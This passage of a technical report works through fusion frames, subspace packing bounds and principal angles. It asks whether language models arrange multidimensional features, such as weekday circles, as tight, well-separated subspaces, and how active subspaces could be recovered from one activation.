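where $\mathrm{diag}$ lists the entries on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix. Each axis lies in two of the planes, so $S = 2I_3$ and the fusion frame is tight with $A = Gb/d = 2$. The point $(3,1,2)$ has the projections $(3,1,0)$, $(3,0,2)$ and $(0,1,2)$. They add up to $(6,2,4)$, and halving the sum returns the point.

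Now remove the $xz$ plane. The remaining two planes share the $y$ axis, and

$$S = \mathrm{diag}(1,2,1),$$

with eigenvalues 2, 1 and 1. The planes span the space, so they are still a fusion frame, but they cover the $y$ axis twice as heavily as the others. As Casazza and Kutyniok point out, changing the weights does not help. The shared axis always receives $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is more than either of the other axes receives. Any two different planes in three dimensions share a line, so no pair of planes can be tight there.

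This obstacle disappears in spaces as large as a language model's activation space. Casazza and Kutyniok report that when $b$ divides $d$, a tight fusion frame of $G$ $b$-dimensional subspaces exists whenever $Gb \geq d$. In 4,096 dimensions, any number of planes from 2,048 upwards can therefore form a tight fusion frame.

### The floor on average overlap

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(P_g P_h)$ measures the overlap between two subspaces. For two lines, it is the squared inner product of their unit vectors. For larger subspaces, it is the sum of the squared inner products between the orthonormal basis vectors of one and those of the other. The trace runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $b$ for identical ones.

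The counting argument behind the Welch bound extends to this measure. With weights of 1, the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ of $S$ add up to $Gb$. For a fixed sum, the sum of squares is smallest when all eigenvalues are equal, so

$$\mathrm{tr}(S^2) = \sum_{i=1}^d \lambda_i^2 \;\geq\; \frac{(Gb)^2}{d} .$$

Multiplying out $S^2$ gives the same trace in terms of overlaps:

$$\mathrm{tr}(S^2) = \sum_{g,h} \mathrm{tr}(P_g P_h) = Gb + \sum_{g \neq h} \mathrm{tr}(P_g P_h) .$$

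Subtracting $Gb$ and dividing by the $G(G-1)$ ordered pairs leaves

$$\underset{g \neq h}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\, \mathrm{tr}(P_g P_h) \;\geq\; \frac{b\,(Gb - d)}{d\,(G-1)} ,$$

with equality exactly when the fusion frame is tight. For $b = 1$, the right-hand side is the square of the Welch bound. The coordinate planes meet the floor, which is 1 for them, since each pair shares one axis. For two planes in three dimensions the floor is $2/3$, but planes at right angles still overlap by 1.

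Casazza and Kutyniok call $\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$ the *fusion frame potential*, by analogy with the energy of particles that push each other towards right angles. Two planes meeting at 45 degrees, an example from Aceska and Kaczanowski, have a potential of 7. Turning them to 90 degrees lowers it to 6, still above the lower bound of $16/3$. If the weights may vary while the trace of $S$ stays fixed, every local minimum of the potential is a tight fusion frame.

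The potential matters for superposition because it measures interference between features. Suppose a network reads feature $g$ by taking $D_g^\top x$. Another active feature $h$ then adds the unwanted term $D_g^\top D_h z_h$. If the coordinates of $z_h$ are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared length of this term is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(P_g P_h)$. If this holds for every feature, and different features are uncorrelated, the total interference over all readings is $\sigma^2(\mathrm{tr}(S^2) - Gb)$. Tight fusion frames minimize this total, which is the best argument for expecting a network to learn one. The argument applies only to this simple readout, and a network can reduce interference further by reading each feature along directions chosen to avoid the others.

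The argument also changes when features differ in strength. If feature $g$ has variance $w_g^2$ per dimension, and errors in stronger features matter proportionally more, the quantity to minimise is the weighted potential $\sum_{g,h} w_g^2 w_h^2\,\mathrm{tr}(P_g P_h)$. Casazza and Kutyniok give a lower bound for it when the weights are fixed. An arrangement can reach this bound only if the heaviest subspaces are perpendicular to every other subspace and the lighter ones form a tight fusion frame in the remaining dimensions. A subspace counts as heavy if its squared weight exceeds the coverage the lighter ones could spread evenly over those dimensions. Similarly, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions, but they dropped the other features.

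A low average overlap is weak evidence that training arranged the subspaces. Subspaces chosen uniformly at random have an expected overlap of $b^2/d$. For 10,000 planes in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.00098, compared with a floor of 0.00078. For 100,000 planes, the floor is 98% of the random value. As with single vectors, a tight arrangement can contain duplicates. For example, two copies of each coordinate plane in three dimensions give $S = 4I_3$. Ruling out duplicates requires a condition on individual distances, such as equal distances between all pairs of subspaces.

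### From tight subspaces to equal variance

Tightness, as defined so far, describes subspaces, but researchers observe activations. The following derivation connects the two and is original to this report.

Start from the equation for an activation, $x = \sum_g D_g z_g$, with $z_g = 0$ whenever feature $g$ is inactive, and leave out the noise. Assume that

- each $z_g$ has mean zero;
- different features are uncorrelated, so that $\mathbb{E}[z_g z_h^\top] = 0$ for $g \neq h$;
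- each feature spreads evenly within its subspace, so that $\mathbb{E}[z_g z_g^\top] = \sigma_g^2 I_b$.

The covariance matrix of the activations is then

$$\mathbb{E}[x x^\top] = \sum_{g,h} D_g\, \mathbb{E}[z_g z_h^\top]\, D_h^\top = \sum_g \sigma_g^2\, D_g D_g^\top = \sum_g \sigma_g^2\, P_g ,$$

which is a fusion frame operator with weights $w_g = \sigma_g$. The variance of the activations along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top S u$, so the weighted fusion frame is tight exactly when the activations have equal variance in every direction. White noise, which has the same variance in every direction and no correlation between directions, would add a multiple of the identity and leave this conclusion unchanged.

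A weekday circle of radius $r$ satisfies the assumptions about a single feature if the seven days are equally likely, because their mean is then zero and their covariance is $\frac{r^2}{2} I_2$. If a weekday appears in a fraction $p$ of inputs, then $\sigma_g^2 = p\,r^2/2$, so a rare feature can have a small weight even if its circle is large. The assumptions also allow two features to tend to occur together, as weekdays and months probably do, provided that the position on one circle does not help predict the position on the other.

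Other features fit less well. Engels and colleagues found cones for weekdays and months, and the points of a cone do not average to zero. Activations would spread unevenly in a subspace that contained both the month circle and its smaller ripples, although each ripple could have its own plane.

There is also some evidence against uncorrelated contributions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the vectors that adjacent layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream. Many pairs partly oppose each other, most of them with cosine similarities between −0.15 and −0.25. Vectors taken from different tokens have an average cosine similarity close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This evidence is indirect because a layer's contribution usually mixes many features, but it is what one would see if one layer partly removed what the previous layer added.

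### How uneven activation variance is

Variance in real activations is far from equal across directions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten language models and found that one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If variance were equal across 4,096 dimensions, each direction would hold 0.024%. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any direction. It would be 4,096 in the equal case, but is below 1.5 in these layers.

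Much of this comes from *massive activations*, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first in a text. They attract attention from other positions and depend little on what the text is about. The table gives the share of variance in the leading direction before and after Delisle and Tan excluded some tokens.

| Model | Tokens excluded | Share before | Share after |
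|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | First position | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, middle layer | First position | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 7 | 0.8% with extreme lengths | 99.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 18 | 0.8% with extreme lengths | 99.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 30 | 0.8% with extreme lengths | 75.0% | 7.9% |

The leading share also depends on passage length. In Pythia-160M, it fell from 88% for passages of 128 tokens to 33% for passages of 2,049, presumably because first positions make up less of the data in longer passages. Even the smaller shares are very uneven, with Llama's 3% still about 120 times an equal share.

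Stable rank depends only on the largest variance. The *participation ratio* uses the whole spectrum. For the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} ,$$

and it equals $d$ only when the variance is equal everywhere. Under the assumptions of the derivation, it is $(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2/\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$, so a high fusion frame potential means a low participation ratio. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models of the size of GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions. The ratio dropped to about ten in the middle of the network and rose to seventy or more at the last layer.

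These measurements rule out equal variance in the models studied, but they do not show that the subspaces themselves cover the space unevenly, because the weights could be responsible. One very strong feature is enough to break tightness in the data, however well the subspaces are arranged. For example, the coordinate planes are tight with equal weights, but if the feature in the $xy$ plane has ten times the variance of each of the other two, the covariance becomes $\mathrm{diag}(11, 11, 2)$. No rearrangement could even it out, because a tight fusion frame needs $w_g^2 \leq A$ for every subspace, and the $xy$ plane has $w_g^2 = 10$ while $A$ would have to be 8. The unweighted version of the arrangement claim can only be tested on the subspaces themselves.

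Unequal variance is not necessarily a defect either. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a literature that first treated it as a defect because it makes unrelated texts look similar. Later work found that equal variance in every direction can conflict with forming clusters and separating classes with a linear map.

High variance along a direction is also a poor guide to whether the model uses that direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the angle between the direction of a model's prediction and the main axes of variance, and found averages of 84 to 87 degrees across ten instruction-tuned models. These angles show little alignment, but two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular. Oskin warns against reading too much into such angles.

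Equal variance also depends on the choice of coordinates. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that we can apply any invertible linear map to a layer's activations and undo it in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes. In a small image classifier, one such map left every prediction unchanged but altered about 28% of the nearest neighbours among the activations. Another possible map, *whitening*, makes the variance equal in every direction by multiplying centred activations by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. Transformers allow less freedom than Cain's examples because their normalisation steps divide by a measure of the activation's length, which a general linear map changes.

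Whitening does not make the subspaces tight, even where it is allowed. In the example of two planes sharing the $y$ axis, whitening shrinks the $y$ coordinate by a factor of $\sqrt2$. This makes the total variance equal in all three directions but the spread within each plane uneven. The planes themselves do not change, and no weights can make them tight. Equal variance therefore implies tightness only if each feature spreads evenly within its subspace, which has to be checked separately.

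Whitening the data before training a dictionary can still be useful. Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, found that a few dictionary entries predicted known concepts about 7% better with whitening, though reconstruction was slightly worse. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the reconstruction error outside the leading direction by 39%, though the total error more than doubled. These gains come from rescaling the data for training and do not indicate that the network's own features are tight.

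### Noise and lost subspaces

The frame literature offers another possible reason to expect tightness, which is robustness. Kutyniok, Pezeshki and colleagues (2007), in *Robust Dimension Reduction, Fusion Frames, and Grassmannian Packings*, consider a random signal $x$ and a separate noisy measurement of its part in each subspace,

$$y_g = P_g x + n_g, \qquad g = 1, \dots, G .$$

The noise is white with variance $\sigma_n^2$ and independent of the signal, and the noise in different measurements is uncorrelated. A receiver combines all the measurements with the best linear estimator of $x$. If the signal has the same variance $\sigma_x^2$ in every direction and all weights are 1, the mean squared error is

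$$\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\sigma_x^2} + \dfrac{\lambda_i}{\sigma_n^2}} ,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are again the eigenvalues of $S$. Each term falls as its $\lambda_i$ grows, but by less and less, so for a fixed total $Gb$ the error is smallest when all eigenvalues are equal. This means that the fusion frame is tight. The advantage can be small. With both variances equal to 1, the coordinate planes give an error of 1. Three planes evenly spaced around a shared line give 1.05.

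Kutyniok and colleagues then consider what happens when some measurements are lost and the receiver keeps using the original estimator. They assume a tight fusion frame and, again, equal signal variance. Losing subspace $g$ adds an error proportional to its dimension, so the worst-case error is smallest when all subspaces have the same dimension. Losing a pair adds a further term proportional to $\mathrm{tr}(P_g P_h)$, so it is best for the subspaces to be equally far apart and as far apart as possible. For the coordinate planes, the error rises from 1 to 1.44 after one loss and to 2.11 after two, compared with 3 when there are no measurements.

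These results do not transfer well to neural networks. The most basic mismatch is in the measurements. A sensor network takes $G$ separate readings with separate noise, so combining them averages some of the noise away. A layer of a neural network receives one activation. If noise $\varepsilon$ has disturbed it, every projection contains part of the same disturbance, and combining them under a tight fusion frame gives

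$$\frac{1}{A} \sum_g P_g (x + \varepsilon) = x + \varepsilon ,$$

with all the noise still in place. The goal is different as well. The receiver wants $x$, which the next layer already has up to noise, whereas the network needs the values of individual features.

The assumption of equal signal variance also fails, as the measurements above show, and this affects the conclusion. Kutyniok and colleagues state their result on noise for any signal covariance, but they compare frames with the same upper bound $B$. If the total number of measured dimensions is fixed instead, uneven coverage works better for an uneven signal. Suppose a signal in the plane has variances 4 and 1 along the two axes, the noise has variance 1, and the receiver measures along two lines. Perpendicular lines form a tight fusion frame and give an error of 1.30. Tilting both towards the stronger axis until they are 68 degrees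 apart lowers the error to 1.23.

Networks do not treat disturbances evenly either. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses a linear approximation to follow small disturbances from the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B to the last. Of 4,096 input directions, only about seven have much effect at the end. In OLMo, this bottleneck was much weaker before training than after, so training produced most of the effect. Even if a disturbance starts out white, protecting every direction equally would mostly protect directions that hardly affect the output.

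In ordinary use, a language model does not lose subspaces the way a sensor network loses a cluster that stops transmitting. Researchers do remove subspaces on purpose, but the results suggest that activations differ from the systems the theorems describe. In the theorems, all subspaces carry views of one signal, and the remaining views partly make up for a missing one. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the character-count subspace, the rest of the activation did not fully replace the missing count.

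## Measuring and packing subspaces

The other half of the arrangement claim is that the closest subspaces are as far apart as possible. Tightness does not guarantee this, because it does not rule out duplicate subspaces, so we also need a measure of the distance between each pair. One angle is enough to define the distance between two lines. Two planes need two angles, because they can share one direction and be perpendicular in another, and there is more than one reasonable way to combine those angles into a distance.

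### Principal angles

Two $b$-dimensional subspaces $g$ and $h$ have $b$ *principal angles*. The first, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in $g$ and a unit vector in $h$. The second, $\theta_2$, is the smallest such angle when both vectors must be perpendicular to the pair that gave $\theta_1$. Each later angle is defined the same way, with vectors perpendicular to all earlier pairs, so $\theta_1 \leq \theta_2 \leq \dots \leq \theta_b$. All the angles are between 0 and 90 degrees.

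Dhillon, Heath and colleagues (2007), in *Constructing packings in Grassmannian manifolds via alternating projection*, describe a more convenient way to compute them:

1. Multiply the two orthonormal bases to get the $b \times b$ matrix $D_g^\top D_h$, which lists the inner products between their basis vectors.
2. Compute its singular value decomposition, $D_g^\top D_h = U C V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices and $C$ is diagonal with entries $c_1 \geq c_2 \geq \dots \geq c_b \geq 0$.
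3. Read off the angles from $\cos\theta_k = c_k$.

The matrices $U$ and $V$ rotate the two bases so that the $k$th vector of one overlaps only with the $k$th vector of the other. Choosing different bases for the same subspaces would change $U$ and $V$ but not $C$.

For the $xy$ and $xz$ planes in three dimensions, with the coordinate axes as bases,

$$D_{xy}^\top D_{xz} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

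The cosines are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The planes share the $x$ axis and are otherwise perpendicular.

The cosines also describe interference, the unwanted term $D_g^\top D_h z_h$ that an active feature $h$ adds to the reading of feature $g$. If $z_h$ has length 1, the length of this term lies between the smallest and the largest cosine, depending on the direction of $z_h$. In the example, the term has length 1 when the value of $h$ lies on the $x$ axis and length 0 when it lies on the $z$ axis.

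### Chordal and spectral distance

The *chordal distance* uses all the angles:

$$d_c^2 = \sum_{k=1}^b \sin^2\theta_k = b - \mathrm{tr}(P_g P_h) = \tfrac12 \,\| P_g - P_h \|^2 ,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared matrix entries. The last form explains the name. Apart from a constant factor, it is the length of the straight line, or chord, between the two projection matrices.

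The *spectral distance* is $\sin\theta_1$, which uses the smallest angle alone. For a whole set of subspaces, the matching quantity is the *subspace coherence*,

$$\mu = \max_{g \neq h}\, \cos\theta_1(g,h) .$$

Making the smallest spectral distance as large as possible is the same as making $\mu$ as small as possible.

Chordal distance determines the average interference between two subspaces, and spectral distance determines the worst case. If $z_h$ has length 1 and a random direction, the expected squared leak is $\mathrm{tr}(P_g P_h)/b$, the average of the squared cosines. The largest possible squared leak is $\cos^2\theta_1$. The same distinction appears in research on lost measurements, where Kutyniok and colleagues minimised the average error and arrived at equal chordal distances. Bodmann had earlier minimised the worst error, which led to the stricter condition of equal angles.

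Conway, Hardin and Sloane (1996), in *Packing Lines, Planes, etc*, also tried the *geodesic distance*, $\sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_b^2}$. It is not differentiable everywhere, which hindered their optimiser, and it generally produced less symmetric arrangements. The chordal and geodesic distances can also favour different arrangements. For three planes in four dimensions, the best chordal packing they found has two angles of 60 degrees between every pair of planes, while the best geodesic packing has angles of 30 and 90 degrees.

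### The packing problem and its bounds

Subspace packing is the problem of placing $G$ subspaces of dimension $b$ in $d$ dimensions so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. Mathematicians call the set of all $b$-dimensional subspaces a *Grassmannian*, so a solution is an optimal Grassmannian packing. Conway and colleagues first studied lines, because an oncologist wanted to separate laser beams aimed at a tumour, and then planes, because statisticians wanted a representative set of two-dimensional views of their data.

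For chordal distance, an upper limit follows from the floor on average overlap derived for tight fusion frames. The largest overlap $\mathrm{tr}(P_g P_h)$ cannot be smaller than the average one, and the squared distance is $b$ minus the overlap. The smallest squared distance therefore satisfies the *simplex bound*:

$$\min_{g \neq h}\, d_c^2 \;\leq\; \frac{b(d-b)}{d}\cdot\frac{G}{G-1} .$$

Equality in the bound requires a tight fusion frame in which all pairs of subspaces are equally far apart. For $b = 1$, the bound is another form of the Welch bound, as Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017) point out in *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames*.

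Conway and colleagues derived the simplex bound geometrically. Subtracting $\frac{b}{d} I_d$ from each projection matrix turns every subspace into a point on a sphere in a space of $\frac{d(d+1)}{2} - 1$ dimensions. A few points on a sphere are best spread out as a regular simplex, the generalisation of the triangle and the tetrahedron, in which all distances are equal. A simplex can have at most one more point than the space has dimensions, so the bound cannot be met when $G$ exceeds $\frac{d(d+1)}{2}$. Above that number, some pair of points must be at an angle of 90 degrees or less on the sphere, which gives the stronger *orthoplex bound*, $d_c^2 \leq b(d-b)/d$. An orthoplex is the generalised octahedron, whose corners lie in both directions along every axis. It has $(d-1)(d+2)$ corners in this space, so no larger set of subspaces can meet the orthoplex bound.

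| Number of subspaces | Limit on the smallest $d_c^2$ | Range for planes in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| $G \leq d/b$ | $b$ (all perpendicular) | Up to 2,048 |
| $d/b < G \leq d(d+1)/2$ | Simplex bound | 2,049 to 8,390,656 |
| $G > d(d+1)/2$ | Orthoplex bound | Above 8,390,656 |

The simplex bound would therefore be the relevant one for a language model with tens or hundreds of thousands of planar features. Having few enough subspaces does not guarantee that an arrangement meets the bound. Fifteen planes in five dimensions are within the limit, for example, but computer searches by Conway and colleagues strongly suggest that no such set meets the bound.

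### Equal distances and equal angles

An *equichordal tight fusion frame* is a tight fusion frame in which every pair of subspaces is the same chordal distance apart. These are exactly the arrangements that meet the simplex bound. Kutyniok and colleagues proved that if all the chordal distances in a fusion frame are equal, it is tight exactly when that distance equals the bound.

The spectral distance has its own bound. The largest squared cosine of a pair is at least the average of its $b$ squared cosines, so dividing the floor on overlap by $b$ gives

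$$\mu^2 \;\geq\; \frac{Gb - d}{d(G-1)} .$$

Equality requires an *equi-isoclinic tight fusion frame*, a tight fusion frame in which all principal angles between all pairs of subspaces are equal. Such a frame is always equichordal. The angle condition is equivalent to $P_g P_h P_g = \mu^2 P_g$ for every pair, so projecting any vector in one subspace onto another multiplies its length by the same factor $\mu$. If the weekday and month planes had this relation, every month would leak equally strongly into the weekday reading.

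Such arrangements are easy to build from equiangular tight frames. Fickus and colleagues multiply each coordinate of each vector by the $b \times b$ identity matrix. With $b = 2$, the three vectors at 120 degrees in the plane become three planes in four dimensions, and the cosines of both principal angles between any two planes are $1/2$.

### Why the choice of distance matters

The three coordinate planes in three dimensions meet the simplex bound, which is $\frac{2 \cdot 1}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{2} = 1$. Each pair has principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, so $d_c^2 = 0 + 1 = 1$. This packing is optimal by chordal distance, but every pair of planes shares a line, so $\mu$ has its worst possible value of 1.

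No other choice of planes would avoid the shared lines. The spectral bound does not show this, since it only requires $\mu$ to be at least 0.71. In *Dimension-counting bounds for equi-isoclinic subspaces*, Iverson and O (2025) proved that $\mu \geq 1/\lfloor d/b \rfloor$ when $G > d/b > 1$. For planes in three dimensions, this bound is 1, which accounts for the shared lines. For planes in 4,096 dimensions, it is only $1/2048$, so forced intersections of this kind are not a concern in a large model.

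Four planes in four dimensions show that the choice of distance matters even when good alternatives exist. Start with four vectors of two complex numbers each:

$$(1,\, 0), \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3},\; \sqrt{\tfrac23}\;\omega^k\right) \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, \qquad \omega = e^{2\pi i/3} .$$

The inner product of any two has absolute value $1/\sqrt3$, so they span four equiangular complex lines. Now write each complex number as two real ones, its real and imaginary parts. Each vector $v$ becomes a point in four real dimensions, and $iv$ becomes a second point perpendicular to it. The complex line through $v$ therefore becomes a real plane. A complex inner product $r e^{i\varphi}$ becomes a $2 \times 2$ matrix that rotates by $\varphi$ and multiplies by $r$, and both singular values of such a matrix are $r$. Every pair of planes thus has two cosines of $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$,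 and

$$d_c^2 = 2 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac43 ,$$

which is exactly the simplex bound.

The four-plane packing that Conway and colleagues describe also has a squared chordal distance of $4/3$ for all six pairs. Only two of the pairs have cosines of 0.577 and 0.577, and the other four have cosines of 0.816 and 0. The average squared leak is still $1/3$ for every pair, because $0.816^2$ is twice $0.577^2$. But the worst leak is 41% larger than in a packing where all the cosines are 0.577, and a search that optimizes only chordal distance does not penalize this difference.

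The table gives the largest cosine in several of their best chordal packings of planes in four dimensions, next to the lowest value the spectral bound allows. The cosines are calculated from the reported angles and coordinates.

| Planes | Smallest $d_c^2$ | Largest cosine | Spectral bound on $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
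| 10 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The first four packings meet the simplex bound, and the last meets the orthoplex bound even though some of its planes share a line. For 6, 10 and 18 planes, no arrangement can reach the value in the last column. Iverson and O cite a formula for the size of the largest equi-isoclinic set when $d = 2b$. By this formula, the largest such set of planes in four dimensions has four planes.

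The two distances can disagree only by a limited amount. In an arrangement that meets the simplex bound, the squared cosines of each pair add up to $b$ times the spectral bound on $\mu^2$, so the largest cosine can exceed the spectral bound on $\mu$ by a factor of at most $\sqrt b$. For planes this factor is 1.41, and the packings of 4, 6 and 10 planes reach it. For eight-dimensional features it would be 2.8, so the choice of distance matters more for larger subspaces.

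### Computing packings

Conway and colleagues searched for packings by treating the subspaces like particles that repel each other, with thousands of random starts. Dhillon and colleagues used *alternating projection*, which works on the $Gb \times Gb$ matrix of all the blocks $D_g^\top D_h$. A solution must satisfy two kinds of condition. The diagonal blocks must be identity matrices, and the other blocks must be no larger than a target. The matrix must also come from real vectors in $d$ dimensions, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues and at most $d$ positive ones. Either kind of condition is easy to enforce alone, so the method alternates between them:

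1. Draw random subspaces, reject any that are too close to those already drawn, and form the matrix.
2. Reset the diagonal blocks to the identity, and scale down every other block that exceeds the target.
3. Keep only the $d$ largest eigenvalues. Shift them all by the same amount, setting any that become negative to zero, so that they add up to $Gb$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 5,000 times, then rescale the matrix and factor it to recover the subspaces.

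For chordal distance, the size of a block is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For spectral distance, it is the block's largest singular value.

The method is not guaranteed to find a solution. For up to 25 lines in three to five dimensions, its best results were usually within tenths or hundredths of a degree of the best known packings. One exception was 19 lines in five dimensions, where it fell short by 1.76 degrees. The best known packing in that case is the 20-line packing with one line removed, and Dhillon and colleagues suggest that such arrangements may be hard to find.

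Numerical results also don't prove that an exact solution exists. Conway and colleagues listed more than 750 cases that appeared to meet one of the bounds to about seven decimal places, but warned that this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. For planes in ten dimensions, the ratio to the simplex bound falls so gradually after 27 planes that a true shortfall is hard to distinguish from rounding error. *Optimal simplices and codes in projective spaces* (2013) later gave techniques for proving that many such arrangements exist.

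These searches do not reach the scale of a language model. For 10,000 planes, the matrix in alternating projection has 20,000 rows, and Dhillon and colleagues caution that their method may do badly when $d$ or $G$ is large. In special cases, larger packings have been proven to exist. *Conference signals* (2026) proves that for every odd $n \geq 3$ there is an equi-isoclinic tight fusion frame of $n$ two-dimensional subspaces in $n - 1$ dimensions, if complex numbers are allowed. Taking $n = 2049$ and converting to real numbers as above gives 2,049 four-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, with every cosine equal to 0.022. This perfect packing has about twice as many feature dimensions as would fit if the subspaces were perpendicular, but the proof does not construct it.

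### Subspaces of different dimensions

Features in one model can have different dimensions. The weekday circle spans two dimensions, while the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs about six. Comparing raw overlaps is then misleading because larger subspaces overlap more by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, two random planes have an expected overlap of 0.0010, while a random plane and a random six-dimensional subspace have an expected overlap of 0.0029.

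Casazza, Haas and colleagues (2019), in *A notion of optimal packings of subspaces with mixed-rank and solutions*, solve this problem by extending the construction of Conway and colleagues. Subtracting $\frac{b_g}{d} I_d$ from $P_g$ puts subspaces of different dimensions on spheres of different radii. Dividing by the radius then puts them all on the same unit sphere, where the inner product between two of them is

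$$c_{gh} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_g P_h) - b_g b_h/d}{\sqrt{b_g\left(1 - b_g/d\right)\; b_h\left(1 - b_h/d\right)}} .$$

Like a correlation, $c$ is zero when the overlap is what chance would produce and positive when the overlap is larger. In three dimensions, the $z$ axis and the $xy$ plane have $c = -1$, so they are at opposite points of the sphere. The $x$ axis and the $xy$ plane have $c = 0.5$.

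Casazza and colleagues call a set of subspaces *optimally spread* if its largest $c_{gh}$ is as small as possible for the given dimensions. They prove that every such set is a fusion frame, and they construct infinite families of examples. When all dimensions are equal, the definition reduces to packing by chordal distance. It has the same weakness as chordal distance: it depends only on the total overlap, so it can permit a pair with one very small angle.

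### What a packing predicts about features

Suppose a network packed 10,000 planar features into 4,096 dimensions as well as the bounds allow. In an equi-isoclinic arrangement, every principal angle between two planes would be 88.9 degrees, with a cosine of 0.020. If the arrangement were only equichordal, the two angles between a pair of planes could differ, but neither could be smaller than 88.4 degrees.

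Random planes would look similar to a packing in most respects, since the larger cosine of a typical random pair is about 0.03. But 10,000 random planes form 50 million pairs, and the largest cosine among them would be about 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees. A packing would have no pairs this close, so an unusually narrow spread of angles would be a sign of one.

The case for minimising the largest overlap is strongest when features rarely occur together. If only feature $h$ is active, with $z_h$ of length at most 1, the reading of every inactive feature has length at most $\mu$, and a threshold at $\mu$ removes these false readings. It also removes real values weaker than $\mu$, so a smaller $\mu$ preserves more information. The closest pair of subspaces determines this threshold, so reducing the average overlap helps only if that pair moves apart. When several features are active, their leaks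 can add up. Iverson and O note that a smaller $\mu$ allows more subspaces to be active while the signal remains recoverable.

Whether the features are equally important matters because a packing applies the same limit on overlap to every pair, whereas minimising the weighted fusion frame potential favours keeping the strongest features perpendicular to the rest.

A threshold does not help with features that often occur together. If a text mentions both a weekday and a month, both readings should be nonzero, and each contains a leak from the other that a threshold cannot remove. Minimising error would then favour larger than average angles between those two planes, and smaller angles between planes whose features rarely occur together. The prediction of nearly equal angles therefore applies to unrelated features of similar importance, and systematic differences between related and unrelated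 pairs would not contradict it.

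## Recovering the active subspaces from one activation

Small overlaps between subspaces are useful only if they make activations easier to decode. Suppose a researcher knows all $G$ subspaces and observes one activation, $x = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g + \varepsilon$, in which $s$ of the subspaces are active. The task is to find the active set $S$ (for example, whether the text contains a weekday, a month, or both) and the coordinates $z_g$ (which weekday and which month).

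Given the active set, least squares easily finds the coordinates that best reconstruct $x$. In a simulation by Fel and colleagues with 128 features in 128 dimensions, four of them active at a time, least squares on the true active subspaces recovered about 99% of the variance of each feature's contribution. Finding the active set is much harder because there are about $10^{54}$ ways to choose 20 active blocks out of 4,096, too many to try them all.

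More than one set of active subspaces may also fit the same activation. A point on the $x$ axis lies in both the $xy$ and the $xz$ plane, so the point alone doesn't determine which plane is active. *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals* (Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei, 2009) states that, without noise, a description with at most $s$ active blocks is always unique exactly when no combination of $2s$ blocks adds up to zero unless all its coefficients are zero. This requires $2sb \leq d$, which is stricter than the $sb \leq d$ required for the blocks in one active set to be independent.

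### Why the penalty counts blocks

Fel and colleagues derive a rule for choosing the active set from a simple prior. Each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $z_g = 0$ when it is off. When it is on, $z_g$ is uniformly distributed in a $b$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ and volume $V$. The noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction.

Under this prior, a set of coordinates with $k$ active blocks has the weight

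$$(1-p)^{G-k}\left(\frac{p}{V}\right)^{k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|^2\right).$$

The first two factors come from the prior and the last from the noise. Taking the negative logarithm, dropping constants and multiplying by $\sigma^2$ turns the search for the most probable coordinates into the minimisation of

$$\frac12\Big\|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big\|^2 + \lambda k, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\frac{(1-p)V}{p} .$$

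The penalty depends only on $k$, the number of active blocks, and not on a feature's position within the ball. Since $V$ grows as $R^b$, larger blocks usually have to account for more of the activation to be worth including.

The formula for $\lambda$ is only a rough guide. It compares a probability at zero with a density everywhere else, so the value of $\lambda$ depends on the units of the activations. Researchers often fix the number of active blocks instead.

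Counting active coordinates would treat the weekdays unequally. Monday, at $(1,0)$, would have a count of one, and Tuesday, at $(0.62, 0.78)$, would have a count of two. Rotating the axes would give a different day the lower count, although the plane and the activation stay the same.

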